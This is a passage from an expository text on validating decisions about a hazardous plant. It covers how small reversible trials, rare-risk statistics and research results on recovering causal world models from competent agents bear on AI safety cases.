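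The procedure suits software much better than a plant. A certificate covers one situation, with all the unrecorded influences held fixed, so the researchers had to try many interventions on the same image. Engineers can't see how a ruptured vessel would have responded to a different action. The list of candidates is also an assumption. If no candidate allows for metal that turns brittle when chilled, the procedure gives no reason to test for it.

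### Small and reversible trials

A sensible way to test a dangerous action is to start with a small version of it. The owners might open the valve slightly beyond its usual position, check the vessel, and then open it a little further. But each trial tests the mechanism only over the range it reaches. To decide how far to go next, the owners need an assumption about how fast the risk can change, because the earlier steps can't rule out a threshold in the next one.

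Small trials also provide little evidence about rare outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 10%, the owners need 29 trials without a rupture. For a risk of 1% they need 299, and for one in a million about three million. Understanding the mechanism can reduce these numbers. For example, if a rupture requires the pressure to pass a known limit, every pressure reading gives information about the margin, even in trials without a rupture. But this again assumes that only pressure matters.

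Trials that avoid lasting effects also can't measure them. Closing the valve restores the pressure but doesn't repair a crack. If each rapid vent lengthens a crack slightly, a vessel that would fail after a thousand vents may survive all fifty trials. Engineers should therefore at least inspect the metal as well as count ruptures.

People may also respond differently to a trial than to a permanent change. Lucas calculated that firms react far more strongly to a brief tax credit than to a permanent one of the same size. At the plant, the trial might instead produce the weaker reaction. A maintenance crew that expects the agent to be gone in a month has little reason to change its habits, so the fault rate stays at 20% during the trial. If the owners then make the agent permanent and the crew inspects less often, the trial's result no longer applies. Announcing that the trial might become permanent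 would make the trial more realistic, but also harder to undo.

### Competence as evidence of a causal model

An agent that performs well under many interventions may provide evidence about their effects. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an approximately correct causal model can be recovered from such an agent's behaviour, however it was trained. The paper measures performance by *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible.

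A small example shows how behaviour can reveal a causal effect. Suppose an agent decides only whether to evacuate the control room. Evacuating costs 1, and a rupture with people inside costs 10, so the agent should evacuate whenever the risk of rupture is above 10%. Testers tell it that someone will vent every vessel, but that with probability q someone will deliberately rupture the vessel instead. They raise q until the agent switches to evacuating. If it switches at q = 4.66%, the risk p from venting must satisfy

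q + (1 − q)p = 0.10,

so p is 5.6%, the correct effect of imposed venting. Nobody has to rupture a vessel, because the testers need only the agent's decisions. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, it might switch anywhere between a total risk of 9% and one of 11%, and the testers' estimate of p would lie between 4.5% and 6.6%.

The general proof also relies on finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. It uses *local* interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. If the agent is optimal for every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for all variables that affect its utility. This holds for almost all decision problems, and the only exceptions are finely balanced ones. If the agent has a small amount of regret,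 the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

#### What a validator can do with this

The validator still needs experiments to use the theorem, because the theorem assumes low regret under interventions, and checking that assumption requires knowing what happens under those interventions. Suppose developers trained the evacuation agent on the plant's logs and it wrongly estimated that imposed venting ruptures 14.5% of vessels. The same kind of questioning would accurately recover the agent's estimate of 14.5%, even though that estimate is wrong.

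If the training data and assumptions don't determine the relevant causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret across all these interventions. If one could, the agent's behaviour would reveal a causal model that the data and assumptions left undetermined. A developer who claims such robustness for an agent trained only on logs must therefore be relying on some further assumption, and a validator can ask what it is.

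The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, so it doesn't cover the kind of agent we have mostly been discussing. The assumption holds for evacuating a room but not for venting a vessel. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents whose decisions do affect their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in this way for sequential decisions in 2025.

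Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from a different kind of competence, the ability to achieve long sequences of goals in a single environment. Their algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. From many such choices, the algorithm estimates P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

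√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ limits how far the agent's success rate falls below the best possible, as a fraction of it. Suppose an agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1. An estimate of a 5.6% risk could then be wrong by 3.4 percentage points, and an estimate of a risk of one in a thousand by nearly five in a thousand. An agent can thus be very capable without having learned the probabilities of rare disasters, which are often what a safety case is about.

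Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could help verify the safety of agents whose environments people don't yet know how to model. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the algorithm recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the theorem requires that the agent observe its environment fully and that the environment's rules stay fixed, so it doesn't cover the plant's hidden fault. Even an optimal agent may reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities if it cares only about the immediate result of its action. Richens and colleagues also point out that pursuing new goals in one environment takes less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. An agent's success at many tasks under current conditions is therefore weak evidence about what it would do after someone changed a mechanism.

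Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to work out which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in that state depending on which environment it is in. Recovering the effects of actions from those memories also requires assuming that they are good enough to predict the values of a suitable range of test goals. The first result doesn't apply when the same action is best in both environments. At our first two plants, always venting is safer than never venting whether a fifth or half of the vessels are faulty. An agent choosing between those policies could do well at both plants without learning the fault rate, so doing well there wouldn't be evidence that it could estimate the risk at a third.
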